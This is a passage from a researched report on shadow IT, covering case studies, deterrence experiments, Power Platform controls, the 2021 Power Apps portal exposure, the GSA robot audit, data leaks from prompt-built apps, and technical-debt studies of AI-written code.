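| Replaced by another system | 11 | Technical in all 11, social in 10 | Important task; narrow use in 9 | Spreadsheet for calculating reinsurance risks |
| Taken over by central IT | 4 | Technical in 1 | Important task; wide use; strict policies | Market-data system at a savings bank |
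| Left with the business unit | 8 | Technical in 1 | Important task; narrow use in 6; relaxed policies | Natural-disaster simulation at a reinsurer |

Organisations discontinued 15 of the 27 systems, and 14 of those had both kinds of defect. Fürstenau and colleagues explain that a skilled employee can keep an outdated program going, and a sound program can survive a change of staff, but the risk becomes hard to accept when both the program and its staffing are weak.

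In one case, a subsidiary hired a consultant to equip its waste trucks with GPS computers because central IT had neither the resources nor the will to develop such a system. The devices ran on Windows CE, which soon became outdated. The consultant had set the price too low, and the software firm behind the product went bankrupt. The company dropped the system and postponed any replacement until after a much larger software project.

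Of the 12 systems that organisations kept, two had technical defects and none had social defects. This might mean that social defects matter more, although every system with social defects also had technical ones. The sample therefore cannot show whether a company would remove a technically sound program just because its builder had left.

Whether a defective system was replaced depended on how important its task was. Trust affected how the replacement went. At one IT services firm, an employee had secretly built a planning database with a chaotic structure that nobody else could maintain. Its unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near-failures. Managers involved him in building the new system and let him take ownership of it, so he was willing to share what he knew. Trust was present in only four of the 11 replacements. In some of the others, the researchers describe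 a "hostile takeover" that left the two sides as suspicious as before.

Of the systems that continued, central IT took over four, all under strict policies, and left eight with their departments, all under relaxed ones. Some departments could also refuse to give central IT more control. When central IT at one bank wanted more control over the marketing unit's customer-management system, the unit kept the system and went on developing it with an outside consultant. The bank did add the system to its list of applications.

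Organisations discontinued only two of the eight widely used systems, compared with 13 of the 19 with narrower use. A widely used system tends to have many connections to other systems and routines, so removing it disrupts more work. The two exceptions were easier to give up. One was a file-sharing service with little technical complexity. The other was a customer database whose users had built Excel sheets to complement the replacement, so some of the work probably moved into new shadow IT. Wide use may not be the only reason organisations kept systems. Five of the eight had no recorded defects of either kind, and organisations may have kept them simply because they worked.

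These 27 cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs. The researchers looked for revealing cases and could study only systems that people were willing to discuss. Most profiles rest on one person's account, and someone explaining why a company removed a system is likely to remember its faults. The six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations. The sample contains 11 of them, and five of those 11 are represented by only one system each. Fürstenau and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

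### Why shadow systems came back at a savings bank

Removing a shadow system does not remove the reason somebody built it. In *Shadow systems, risk, and shifting power relations in organizations*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2017) found two opposing cycles at a mid-sized savings bank. When business needs changed and central IT remained distant, departments facing time and cost pressure turned to their own systems, which gave them more power. When people at the bank came to see those systems as a risk, it shut them down or moved them under central IT, and power shifted back. An earlier version of the study, *Shadow IT, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations*, by Fürstenau, Sandner and colleagues, also lists central IT's limited knowledge of the business among the causes.

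The bank's risk-management programmes dealt with existing systems but not the pressures that had led departments to build them, so departments still had reason to build more. At the wholesaler, if central IT deleted the sales dashboard but still needed six months to produce a regional report, another analyst would probably build another dashboard. One bank's experience cannot show how common this cycle is, but it suggests that the number of systems removed is a poor measure of success. A company would also need to know how many new systems had appeared and whether departments were still waiting for what they had requested.

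### Do sanctions or warnings work?

Companies can also try to deter shadow IT, usually by threatening penalties. *Justifying Shadow IT Usage* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2015) explains why threats may fail. It draws on a theory from criminology that people justify breaking a rule to themselves before they break it, which reduces their guilt. An employee with a deadline may decide that there is no alternative, that nobody will be hurt, or that the people who made the rule are unreasonable. Employees may also count past good work as credit against a violation, an excuse known as the "metaphor of the ledger".

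Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees at four organisations. The ledger excuse, that a person's good conduct makes up for breaking a rule, predicted both their intention to use shadow IT and their actual use of it. Excuses and deterrents also affected how much shame employees felt.

Good employees would presumably find the ledger excuse easiest to use, and some evidence suggests that shadow IT users are good employees. In a laboratory experiment, participants who used a shadow system performed significantly better than those who did not (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015, *Are shadow system users the better IS users?*). They were also more motivated and accepted excuses more easily. The shadow system may not have caused the better performance, since motivated people might have done better with any system. Still, the result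 suggests that a company that dismisses people for using shadow IT may lose some of its better staff.

In *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy*, Castellano, Felden and Pinsker (2022) tested penalties and warnings more directly. They asked 229 finance executives to imagine working at a company that allowed only approved software. A new analytics tool would speed up their work but require more access to sensitive data than they had. Central IT would need several weeks to buy and install it, while the executives could do it themselves in half a day. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Germans rated their likelihood of installing it themselves at 5.95 on average, and the Italians at 4.62.

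The researchers then told some participants that violators received formal warnings and that three warnings could lead to dismissal. They told others that a violator would only have a meeting with the head of the department. The averages fell to 4.46 for the Germans and 3.45 for the Italians, but the harsher penalty made no significant difference. A reminder that the company enforced its rule may have mattered more than the severity of the punishment, although the experiment had no group that answered again without reading about a penalty.

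Next, some participants read that other people's downloads of the tool had caused many data breaches, while others read that they had caused none. The first group was significantly less willing to install it. Part of that difference may have come from reassuring the second group, because the overall German average rose to 5.14 at this stage. General security awareness did not make participants more cautious. At the start, Germans with high awareness were more willing to install the tool (6.55) than those with low awareness (5.33).

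The experiment measured intentions at an imaginary company, so its results may not apply to behaviour at work. But Haag and Eckhardt also describe earlier research in which messages that countered employees' excuses were as effective as reminders of penalties. On this limited evidence, a company would do better to explain what has gone wrong with a particular kind of tool than to make its penalties harsher.

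### Ranking systems by what depends on them

A company that discovers many shadow systems has to decide which to examine first. Fürstenau and Rothe (2014), in *Shadow IT Systems*, propose starting with the ones that other systems depend on. They draw the company's applications as a network, link two applications if data passes between them, and calculate two scores for each application.

Degree centrality is the share of other systems that an application is directly linked to. In a network of *g* systems, an application with *d* links scores *d* / (*g* − 1). Betweenness centrality measures how often an application lies on the shortest route between two others. It is the fraction of shortest routes between two other systems that pass through the application, averaged over all (*g* − 1)(*g* − 2) / 2 pairs of other systems.

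Suppose the wholesaler has seven systems. The web shop, order database and warehouse system all exchange data with one another, and the analyst's dashboard reads from the order database. A clerk's freight spreadsheet takes shipment data from the warehouse system and passes the freight costs to the accounts, which feed a payments program. Each system could link directly to six others and could connect 15 pairs of them.

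| System | Direct links | Degree centrality | Pairs connected through it | Betweenness centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse system | 3 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Freight spreadsheet | 2 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Order database | 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Accounts | 2 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Web shop | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments program | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst's dashboard | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

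The freight spreadsheet has fewer direct links than the order database but a higher betweenness score, because it is the only connection between the warehouse and the accounts. If it fails, freight costs stop reaching the accounts. Someone counting only direct links could easily overlook it.

Fürstenau and Rothe tried the method at a recycling company with about 9,000 employees. They used the company's records of the systems behind each step of its waste business and the data flows between them. Of 212 connected applications, a single business unit owned, ran and used 24. Business units owned and ran another 101 that other units used. A tour-planning tool that subsidiaries developed with an outside vendor connected several copies of the company's logistics software. A quotation template and a calculation sheet were also among the 20 applications with the highest betweenness.

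The company's IT manager used the results in a presentation to senior IT management, but Fürstenau and Rothe did not test whether the ranking predicted which failures would do the most damage. The method also leaves out the direction in which data flows, so a dashboard that only reads data can score as highly as a planning tool that sends data to payroll, even though the dashboard's failure would disrupt much less. The analysis excluded any of the company's roughly 400 applications that had no recorded connections.

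The scores also don't measure how sensitive the data is. The analyst's dashboard ties for last in the wholesaler's network, even though its folder contains the database key.

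## Low-code apps and software robots, 2015 to 2024: platform defaults and audits of bots

Low-code platforms let staff build their own applications, but only inside a product where an administrator could list every app, restrict the data it used and remove it once it fell idle. Central IT could in principle see a new app on the day somebody built it, whereas the companies that Fürstenau and colleagues studied had often learned of a shadow system through a breakdown or a reorganisation.

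Microsoft's Power Platform is a useful test of the bargain because Microsoft documents its controls, and their gaps, in some detail. The platform includes Power Apps, an application builder announced in 2015, and Power Automate, which runs automated sequences of steps called flows. Microsoft later added Copilot Studio, which people use to build agents. Administrators divide the platform into environments, separate spaces with their own settings. Every employee has access to the default environment, according to Microsoft's security advice, so a company that adopts the platform has potential builders in every department.

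### What an administrator can see and stop

Apps on the platform reach data through connectors, ready-made links to services such as a database, a mailbox or Dropbox. An administrator controls them with a data policy, which sorts connectors into three groups called business, non-business and blocked. According to Microsoft, the first two names are only labels, and the groups exist to stop any app from using connectors from both. If the wholesaler puts its sales database in the business group and Dropbox in the non-business group, staff can build an app that uses either one, but not one that copies customer records from the database to Dropbox.

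The platform enforces these rules on existing apps as well as new ones. As Microsoft's *Data policies* explains, a maker cannot save an app that uses a blocked connector. When an administrator changes a policy, the platform checks existing apps and suspends any that violate it, usually within an hour and at most within 24 hours. Central IT has no comparable way to stop a script on somebody's laptop.

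| Control | What it does | Default setting or known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data policy | Limits which connectors an app can combine | No policy exists until an administrator creates one |
| Sharing limit | Stops makers from sharing an app with everyone | On by default; "everyone" would include guests who have ever signed in |
| Inventory | Lists apps, flows and agents, with changes showing within 15 minutes | For flows, the owner column keeps showing the creator after somebody else takes over |
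| Clean-up recommendations | Flag apps without a valid owner and apps unused for 60 days | An administrator has to act on them or automate the response |
| Quarantine | Stops people from running an app while its maker can still edit it | Works only for canvas apps, whose makers lay out the screens themselves |

Administrators cannot use the data policies to block Microsoft's own standard connectors, including the one for Outlook, which can send email from a maker's mailbox. An app allowed to read the customer list might therefore be able to email it to an outside address. Microsoft suggests preventing this with separate rules on the mail server. The policies also cannot distinguish between a connection to a test database and a connection to the real one.

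New connectors go into the non-business group unless the administrator changes the default, so staff can start using them before anyone has reviewed them. Microsoft recommends blocking new connectors in the default environment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Connectors and Data Loss Prevention policies*, part of a security blueprint, is stricter and enables only selected standard Microsoft connectors.

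Microsoft has been working on a replacement. As the company describes it, administrators can block any connector, including the core ones, and new connectors start out blocked. A notice that the IT services firm itelio reposted announced the general release of these policies on 4 June 2026, with the feature off until an administrator activates it. According to a later update to the notice, Microsoft had disabled the feature and would announce a new date.

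The analyst's dashboard would have been easier to control as a Power App. Its saved login would have been stored in the platform, where an administrator could disable it, instead of in a file beside a script. Microsoft suggests moving an app with fifteen users, as the dashboard has, from the default environment to a shared one, and using a dedicated environment for apps with more than 30 users or highly confidential data. But the clean-up recommendations would probably have missed the dashboard after the analyst moved to purchasing. Her colleagues still open it, so it is not idle, and she still works for the company, so her account is presumably still a valid owner.

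Microsoft warns that restoring the default environment from a backup can bring back unused and orphaned apps that an administrator had removed.

Several of these controls also arrived years after staff had started building. Vassar's *Announcing Tenant-level hygiene analytics for Power Apps* presented a filter for unused apps, in preview, after a Microsoft conference in November 2021. Microsoft's *Enable quarantine of non-compliant apps* places quarantine in the 2022 release plan. The single inventory of apps, flows and agents became generally available only at the end of January 2026, according to a Microsoft notice that PUPUWEB (2026) reposted. It does not yet work in Microsoft's US government clouds, according to the company's *Power Platform inventory*.

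Administrators had other ways to list apps before 2026, including an optional toolkit they could install. The toolkit can ask makers to explain what their apps are for. Microsoft's *Set up app quarantine components* describes how administrators can also set the toolkit to quarantine an app if its maker doesn't answer within seven days, or another period they choose. The app then stops without anyone having to follow up.

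The inventory covers only what people made on the platform, so a company with a complete list of its Power Apps could still know nothing about scripts that staff or their agents wrote elsewhere.

### How one setting exposed 38 million records

A Power Apps portal is a public website connected to an organisation's data. A health department might use one for vaccination appointments, where visitors should see the free times but not other patients' information. In May 2021, an analyst at UpGuard, a cybersecurity company, found a portal that exposed personal data to anonymous visitors. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company then searched for others and found more than a thousand lists open to the public, across a few hundred portals. Many of those lists may have been harmless, but UpGuard notified 47 organisations whose portals exposed personal information, about 38 million records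 in all.

The cause was a combination of settings. Portals stored data in tables whose default permissions kept anonymous visitors out. But they displayed the data through lists, which ignored those permissions unless the developer switched on a separate option that was off by default. If the developer left that option off and turned on a data feed so that other programs could retrieve the list, anyone could download its contents without logging in.

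Microsoft warned about this in its product documentation, but several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their apps without noticing the problem.

Indiana's health department exposed data on 749,618 people, mostly from Covid-19 contact tracing. The trucking company J.B. Hunt exposed more than 250,000 records containing what looked like Social Security numbers. Microsoft itself exposed 332,000 records of people on its global payroll through a portal for payroll questions. It had moved that service to newer software in October 2020, but the old portal's data was still public in July 2021.

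The total of 38 million counts records, and some people probably appear more than once. American Airlines, for instance, had a list of contacts and another list called "test", both with the same kinds of personal details. Criminals did not necessarily take the exposed data. Indiana obtained access logs from Microsoft and confirmed that only UpGuard had downloaded the state's records. Customers could not see these logs directly, which would have slowed any organisation trying to find out how much harm a portal had done.

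*Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that IT teams rather than business staff built most of the exposed portals, and perhaps all of them. It notes that many companies do not let business staff create public portals, that a carmaker's dealer portal sounds like an IT project, and that a nontechnical employee would be unlikely to turn on a data feed. Forrester inferred this from the kinds of portals involved and did not trace who built each one. The argument is still plausible, and it makes the default look worse, because a sales analyst would presumably make the same mistake that professionals made. Apps that staff later built by prompting an AI have exposed data in a similar way.

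UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Five days later, Microsoft closed the case because it considered the behaviour "by design". UpGuard then contacted the affected organisations one at a time. Some fixed their portals within days, but UpGuard took two weeks to reach the right person at New York's transit authority, using a complaint form, several emails and a mutual friend.

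SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Microsoft eventually changed the default in early August, making portal data inaccessible to the public. Developers of new portals now had to choose to open a list to anonymous visitors. The new default did not correct existing portals, so Microsoft also released a tool to help their owners find open lists.

### Do safer defaults work?

Platforms have good reason to change a risky default rather than warn developers about it, because a safer default also protects developers who never open the settings page, while a warning helps only those who read and understand it. However, there is less evidence than one might expect that changing defaults reduces exposures in practice.

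UpGuard said after the change that the vast majority of the affected apps it had found were no longer public, including all those with sensitive data. But UpGuard had just spent weeks contacting the owners, and Microsoft had notified its government customers. Several government lists were already private by the end of July, before the new default existed. The notifications probably explain most of the fixes to the old portals, and nobody seems to have counted how many new portals leaked data afterwards.

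Customers of Amazon's cloud storage keep files in "buckets", which they can make public or private, and companies have often exposed data by getting the permissions wrong. *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of misconfigured buckets, found that the share of vulnerable buckets rose over time at Amazon and stayed fairly stable at Google. The share at Amazon dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time the company launched a tool for detecting exposed sensitive data and published several articles on bucket security. The tool and articles may have helped, though the study cannot rule out other causes.

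The same study shows that a single private setting may not be enough. Among Amazon's private buckets whose permissions the researchers could read, 5%, or 636 buckets, allowed anyone to change those permissions, so a stranger could have made them public. In April 2023, Amazon began blocking public access to all new buckets by default. This was a much larger intervention than a detection tool, but no one seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of its effect.

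By late 2024, Microsoft's own shared default environment in Power Platform had accumulated tens of thousands of apps and flows, and a mistake in one could affect everybody. Microsoft's *Personal Developer Environments* describes how the company's IT department changed the platform to place each new app, flow or agent in its creator's own environment. If the employee doesn't have one, the platform creates it within seconds. Administrators apply common rules to more than 100,000 of these environments as a group. Each has a known owner, so IT can find the person responsible and remove the whole environment when that person leaves.

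Microsoft reports that new activity in the shared environment fell almost to zero. This is believable even from the vendor, because the platform automatically chooses where new work goes and employees hardly notice. Microsoft also reports that the creation of new flows rose by 32% month over month. This is weaker evidence, since the company gives no figures for earlier months and flow creation may already have been growing, but it is some evidence against the fear that the new arrangement would discourage people from building. Neither figure measures data leaks or errors, and moving new work elsewhere did not by itself clean up the old apps.

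Other companies do not get this arrangement automatically. When Microsoft introduced the routing feature, an administrator had to switch it on and users needed premium licences. Microsoft says that more than 4,500 customers have adopted personal environments.

### An approved robot programme under audit

Defaults can stop someone from accidentally publishing a list, but they do little about work that must continue for as long as a system runs. An audit of software robots at the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, shows that this work can go undone even in an official programme.

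GSA started using bots in 2018 to copy data, fill in forms and send emails. The finance chief's office ran most of the programme and an office within central IT ran the rest. By December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and had decommissioned 24. GSA's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General, examined the programme between October 2022 and March 2024 and published its findings in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024).

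These bots had to go through a demanding approval process, so they were not shadow IT. GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), the policy in force for much of the audit, requires the team behind a bot to assess its effects on privacy, complete a questionnaire and record a narrated video of the bot at work. A security officer reviews the package and enters the bot in an inventory, and more complex bots need a second approval. Bots may not run on employees' own workstations. Unattended bots have their own accounts, with passwords that change frequently.

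The March 2020 version of the policy had also required three kinds of checks after approval. The auditors found that GSA had carried out none of them. In February 2023, four months into the audit, GSA published a new version that removed the requirements or replaced them with much weaker ones under similar headings.

| Required check | Purpose | What happened | What the 2023 policy asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
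| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot reads, writes or moves more data than authorised | The programme never developed the ability to do it | For unattended bots, a description of expected behaviour "where possible and practical" |
| Weekly log reviews | Let the people running a bot spot errors in its work | Those people never had access to the logs | No log review |
| Annual review | Recheck each bot's security and approve its continued use | Nobody completed the reviews | A yearly privacy review; a wider review when the platform's authorisation expires |

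GSA assigned log reviews to bot custodians, the employees who run the bots, but never gave them access to the logs. A manager could have discovered this by asking any custodian for last week's review. Apparently no manager asked, or asking did not lead to a fix, in the two and a half years between the 2020 policy and the start of the audit.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. They may have had a point, since reviewing the logs of 119 bots every week would mean about 6,200 reviews a year, many of them for bots that do routine, harmless work. GSA could have kept weekly reviews for the bots that handle sensitive data, or used software to flag unusual activity and had people review only that. The auditors objected that managers dropped requirements as the audit exposed failures to meet them, without first working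 out which checks the programme needed.

GSA also kept poor records of where its bots worked. Each of its major systems has a security plan, a document that describes the system's protections and every flow of data in and out. The policy required each plan to list the bots that used the system. The auditors chose 20 active bots, identified the 16 systems those bots used, and read the plans. None of the 16 plans met the policy's requirements for bots, and seven did not mention bots. Ten failed to list and authorise the non-human accounts that bots used. The auditors picked the bots by judgement instead of at random, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for all of GSA's systems. However, the 16 systems made up most of the 21 major systems that bots used.

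This failure arose partly because the bot programme knew which systems its bots entered, but the owners of those systems wrote the plans. The programme's security managers said that getting the plans updated was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority. In March 2020, before the audit, GSA had also stopped requiring a system owner's approval and a plan update for bots that it classed as simple. After the auditors pointed out the incomplete plans, GSA turned the remaining requirement into "suggested actions".

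### Who still had access after the bots stopped

The worst results were for the 24 decommissioned bots. A bot's custodians and developers had access to the bot and to the systems and data it worked with. Neither group needed that access once GSA stopped using the bot.

GSA missed the 14-day limit the auditors used for removing access for 55 of the 56 custodians assigned to the 24 bots. Seven custodians of one bot that had handled personal information, including Social Security numbers, kept their access for almost ten months. Eight custodians of decommissioned bots still had access at the time of the audit, and managers removed it promptly when the auditors told them. The programme's director said that GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers.

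The director explained that when GSA set up the programme, nobody had considered how to decommission a bot. Managers had requested access removals informally, so their records were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. They could not document that three custodians' access had been removed.

The programme also let several unattended bots share one account if they needed the same permissions. This saves effort at the start, but GSA can't always close the account when one bot stops, because another may still depend on it.

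The auditors did not report any misuse of the leftover access, and one agency's record is not enough to show how common such lapses are. But unlike a company dealing with hidden scripts, GSA had an inventory and knew who ran each bot and when each one stopped. It had most of the information it needed to remove access, but lacked an instruction telling a particular person to do so and a later check that it had been done.

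### GSA's reply and the follow-up

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disagreed with part of their finding. It objected to a passage about bots deleting thousands of records before anyone noticed, and said its controls made this technically impossible. The auditors replied that the passage described a general risk, drawn from guidance by a group GSA had founded, and did not claim that GSA's bots had done this. GSA also said its policy changes kept the bots secure, but it promised to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots.

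GSA's strongest objection was that its policy only required someone to notify the account managers within 14 days, and set no deadline for removing access. The auditors' description of the policy supports this reading, so whether access was removed "late" is a little less clear than the count of 55 suggests. But this hardly excuses a ten-month delay, or the failure to remove some developers' access at all. GSA also said that it switched off the bots themselves promptly, which would limit what former custodians could do with them, and it accepted that its practices for removing access needed to improve.

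In June 2023, during the audit, GSA introduced a procedure that gave managers 30 days to remove a custodian's access. The auditors criticised it because it did not match the agency's general access policy and left out developers.

The same auditors had also questioned whether the bots were worth having. In November 2023, the GSA Office of Inspector General reported that the agency's claim to save more than 240,000 working hours a year was inaccurate and unreliable, because nobody had checked the hours with the people who used the bots. GSA had also not tracked the bots' costs. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded in June 2026, after limited testing, that the finance office had taken appropriate action on both problems.

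Progress on the security audit has been more mixed. An undated listing by the GSA Office of Inspector General shows four of the seven recommendations still open. The three no longer listed were for GSA to write better procedures, including one for removing access to decommissioned bots. The open ones are for GSA to reassess its bot policy, enforce it, and review the security plans of every system that bots already use.

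## Apps that employees built by prompting, 2023 to 2026: bans, data exposure and upkeep

GSA approved its software robots one at a time and kept a list of them. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employees began using it for work without approval or any record of its use, and some companies banned it. In the best-known case, Samsung barred staff in May 2023 from using generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks, after engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Samsung worried that it could not retrieve or delete material stored on another company's servers.

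In 2023, the main danger was what employees typed into chatbots, which might leak a page of customer records. A chatbot could also write a short program, but the employee still had to find somewhere to run it. Platforms such as Lovable, Base44 and Replit later removed that step by turning a description into a working application and hosting it on the web. An employee can now publish an application that reads all of the customer records.

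### Whether bans and approved tools reduce unapproved use

Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is common, but they provide little information about how to reduce it. In Microsoft's figure of 71% of UK employees, someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as someone who built a customer database with one. Surveys also miss people who hide their use.

To find out whether a ban works, a company would have to measure AI use before and after it, including on private phones and laptops. If chatbot traffic on the office network falls, employees may have stopped using chatbots or switched to their own devices, and nobody seems to have published a measurement that separates the two. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* quotes Tom Levi of the security company CYE as saying that blocking "usually drives the activity into places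 security cannot see", which is plausible but is a practitioner's opinion. The experiment with German and Italian finance executives is partial evidence against this view, since reading about penalties made them less willing to install a forbidden tool.

The evidence for supplying an approved tool instead is similarly thin. Many of the Australian infrastructure operators had approved Microsoft's Copilot, yet nearly all of them still reported unapproved use. An approved chatbot does not end unapproved use, but it may have reduced it here, since nobody knows how much there would have been without Copilot.

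An approved tool also has to do what employees want done. The sales analyst at the wholesaler already had an approved agent, but she lacked an approved place to put her dashboard. Will Bengtson, the security chief at the software company ConductorOne, tells TechTarget that companies should build a "paved path" for deploying apps internally. For the analyst, that would have meant company hosting with a sign-in page and a supported way to read sales data. Microsoft's experience with personal environments suggests that employees will build in a controlled space if their work goes there automatically, but those employees were already using Microsoft's platform.

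### From a description to a public web address

Suppose a customer service clerk at the wholesaler wants a page for tracking returned goods. She opens one of these platforms in her browser and describes the page. A model writes the code, and she previews the page and asks for changes until it does what she wants. When she clicks "publish", the platform gives the app a web address, by default on the platform's own domain, and she sends the link to her colleagues.

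Her app has two main parts. The front end is the code that draws the pages, and it runs in each visitor's browser. The records sit in a database, which for Lovable apps is often hosted by a separate company, Supabase. *Methodology*, published by the security scanner company Escape, explains how the two connect. Supabase automatically creates an interface through which other programs can read and write the database's tables, and the front end sends its requests there, along with a key.

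Any visitor can find that key, because the browser downloads it with the rest of the front end. This is safe if the database checks each request against row-level security rules, which state which records each user may see or change. A rule might let each regional office see only its own returns. Without such rules, a stranger can copy the key and request the whole table directly from the database.

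| Where access can fail | What goes wrong | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility setting | The app is public when the builder meant it for colleagues | Open it, perhaps from a search result |
| Sign-in | The app never asks who the visitor is, or treats everyone as an administrator | Use it as a colleague would, or change its settings |
| Row-level rules | The database accepts any request that carries the ordinary key | Download or alter other people's records |
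| Service key | The front end contains a key with much wider rights | Get past the row-level rules |
| Key to another system | The front end contains a login for, say, the sales database | Query that system directly |

The clerk could easily miss all five problems. She would enter a return, see it appear in the list and correctly conclude that the app works. To test its security, she would have to both try to get in as a stranger and send requests directly to the database. Lovable can help write row-level rules, but Escape points out that users still need to review them, which is difficult without a security background.

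One small tool can have several of these failures. Krti Tallam of KamiwazaAI gave TechTarget a composite example based on cases she had seen more than once. An internal dashboard with customer data was published through the platform's usual route, with no sign-in and an access key in the front-end code. The analyst's dashboard at the wholesaler is a little safer because her key is in a file beside the script, not in the page that visitors download.

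### What Red Access found in May 2026

Red Access, an Israeli security company, looked for exposed apps made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. These platforms put apps on their own domains by default, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other search terms, according to PPC Land's (2026) summary of Wired's reporting. An ordinary web search could therefore turn up an app whose address the builder had shared only with colleagues.

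News accounts disagree about what Red Access's researchers counted. Axios's *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports 380,000 publicly accessible assets, including about 5,000 with sensitive corporate data. PPC Land describes the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security controls, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News (2026), Red Access reported more than 380,000 public assets, of which roughly 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data. TechTarget's figure of 40% of 5,000 matches this. Red Access therefore considered about 2,000 apps sensitive, and Axios's figure of 5,000 is too high.

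Those 2,000 apps are about 0.5% of the 380,000 public assets, but this is not the chance that an employee's app will leak, because the total excludes apps that builders kept private and presumably includes many ordinary websites meant for the public. The search would also have missed apps that customers hosted on their own domains. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, thinks those would add thousands more exposed apps.

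Axios confirmed that it could open several of the apps, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's full customer service conversations. According to PPC Land, Wired also found several apps still online but could not be certain that their data was real or as sensitive as it looked. Joel Margolis, a security researcher consulted by Wired, said such apps may contain placeholder or test data, but he considered the underlying problem real and widespread.

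Wix, which owns Base44, said that anyone could easily fabricate an app that seemed to hold real user data, and that two examples Wired had shared looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data. Red Access replied that it had contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen exposed apps, who confirmed the exposure. It also showed Wired anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked the researchers for the warning. These responses give good reason to believe that companies exposed real data this way. The total of 2,000 is much less certain, because nobody outside Red Access seems to have checked how it decided that an app "looked corporate" or that its data was sensitive.

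Three of the platforms also complained about how Red Access had reported the problem. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said Red Access gave Replit only 24 hours before going to the press and did not share a list of affected users. Lovable and Base44 said they had not received the web addresses they needed to investigate. The complaints are reasonable if the aim was to get the apps closed quickly. Netlify did not respond to reporters.

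The platforms held their users responsible for the exposures. Masad said that people can open public apps because that is what "public" means, and that users can change the setting with one click. Lovable said that configuring an app is ultimately its creator's responsibility. But the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public by default, and an inexperienced builder may not know the setting exists. Microsoft had defended its open Power Apps lists in a similar way in 2021, before it changed the default.

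A platform has a harder problem than Microsoft did, because many of its customers want public websites and it cannot easily tell a restaurant's menu from a hospital's staff rota published by mistake. The hospital could spot the mistake immediately only if it knew the app existed.

Red Access has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that monitors employees' web sessions. In its article, the company argues that other kinds of security product miss these apps, and it ends by offering a free audit. The apps that Axios opened are real regardless, but this interest is a reason to rely on the checked examples more than on the totals.

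### Escape's scan of 5,600 apps

Red Access mostly looked at what a visitor could see. Escape went further and examined the code and interfaces behind the pages. It collected about 4,000 apps from a directory where Lovable users announce their work, and added others from Base44, Create.xyz and similar platforms, partly through Reddit posts and a search engine for internet-connected systems. The final set contained 5,600 web applications. (TechTarget gives the number as 1,400, but Escape's own account says 5,600.)

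The scanner read each app's front-end code to find keys and interface addresses, then tested whether those interfaces accepted requests they should refuse. Escape avoided destructive tests and excluded sites it could identify as belonging to schools or health services. The scan found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as access keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. Most of the vulnerabilities could be exploited without logging in, and some front ends contained Supabase service keys.

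One app can have many vulnerabilities, so the 2,000 vulnerabilities found in 5,600 apps do not show what share of the apps were unsafe. Escape calls its results a lower bound because a more aggressive scan would have found more. That is probably true of the apps it scanned, but most of them came from a directory where makers were promoting their apps to the public. Internal tools may have more or fewer flaws, so the scan is better evidence of how prompt-built apps leak data than of how often employees' apps do.

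### How AI-written code ages

An app closed to outsiders may still stop working or give wrong answers when something it depends on changes. Programmers call shortcuts that save time at first but make later changes harder "technical debt". Most research on whether AI tools add to this debt uses public code repositories, where researchers can see every change to a program and often tell which ones an AI tool wrote.

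*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It measured how the adopters changed relative to the other projects, to account for general trends in software. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30% and stayed up. Code complexity rose by 41%, and not only because there was more code. Further analysis suggested the extra warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down.

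Most of those projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. But half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so they are closer to internal tools, at least in size, than a large company's main product is.

A more recent study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), analysed 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, that carried the mark of one of five AI coding tools. It ran the same automatic checks on the code before and after each commit to find the problems the commit had added. About 9% of the commits added at least one problem, for a total of 484,366. Of these problems, 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change, 6% were errors that could make the program fail, and 5% were possible security problems.

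The most common code smell was catching every kind of error without distinguishing between them. In one example, Claude Code wrote code that tried to read a data file and carried on if anything went wrong. The maintainers fixed it within hours. The same flaw would be more troublesome in the analyst's dashboard, because if the script failed to read one region's orders, the page might show a low total and no error message.

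Liu and colleagues also checked whether each problem was still there in the latest version of the code.

| Time since the AI commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
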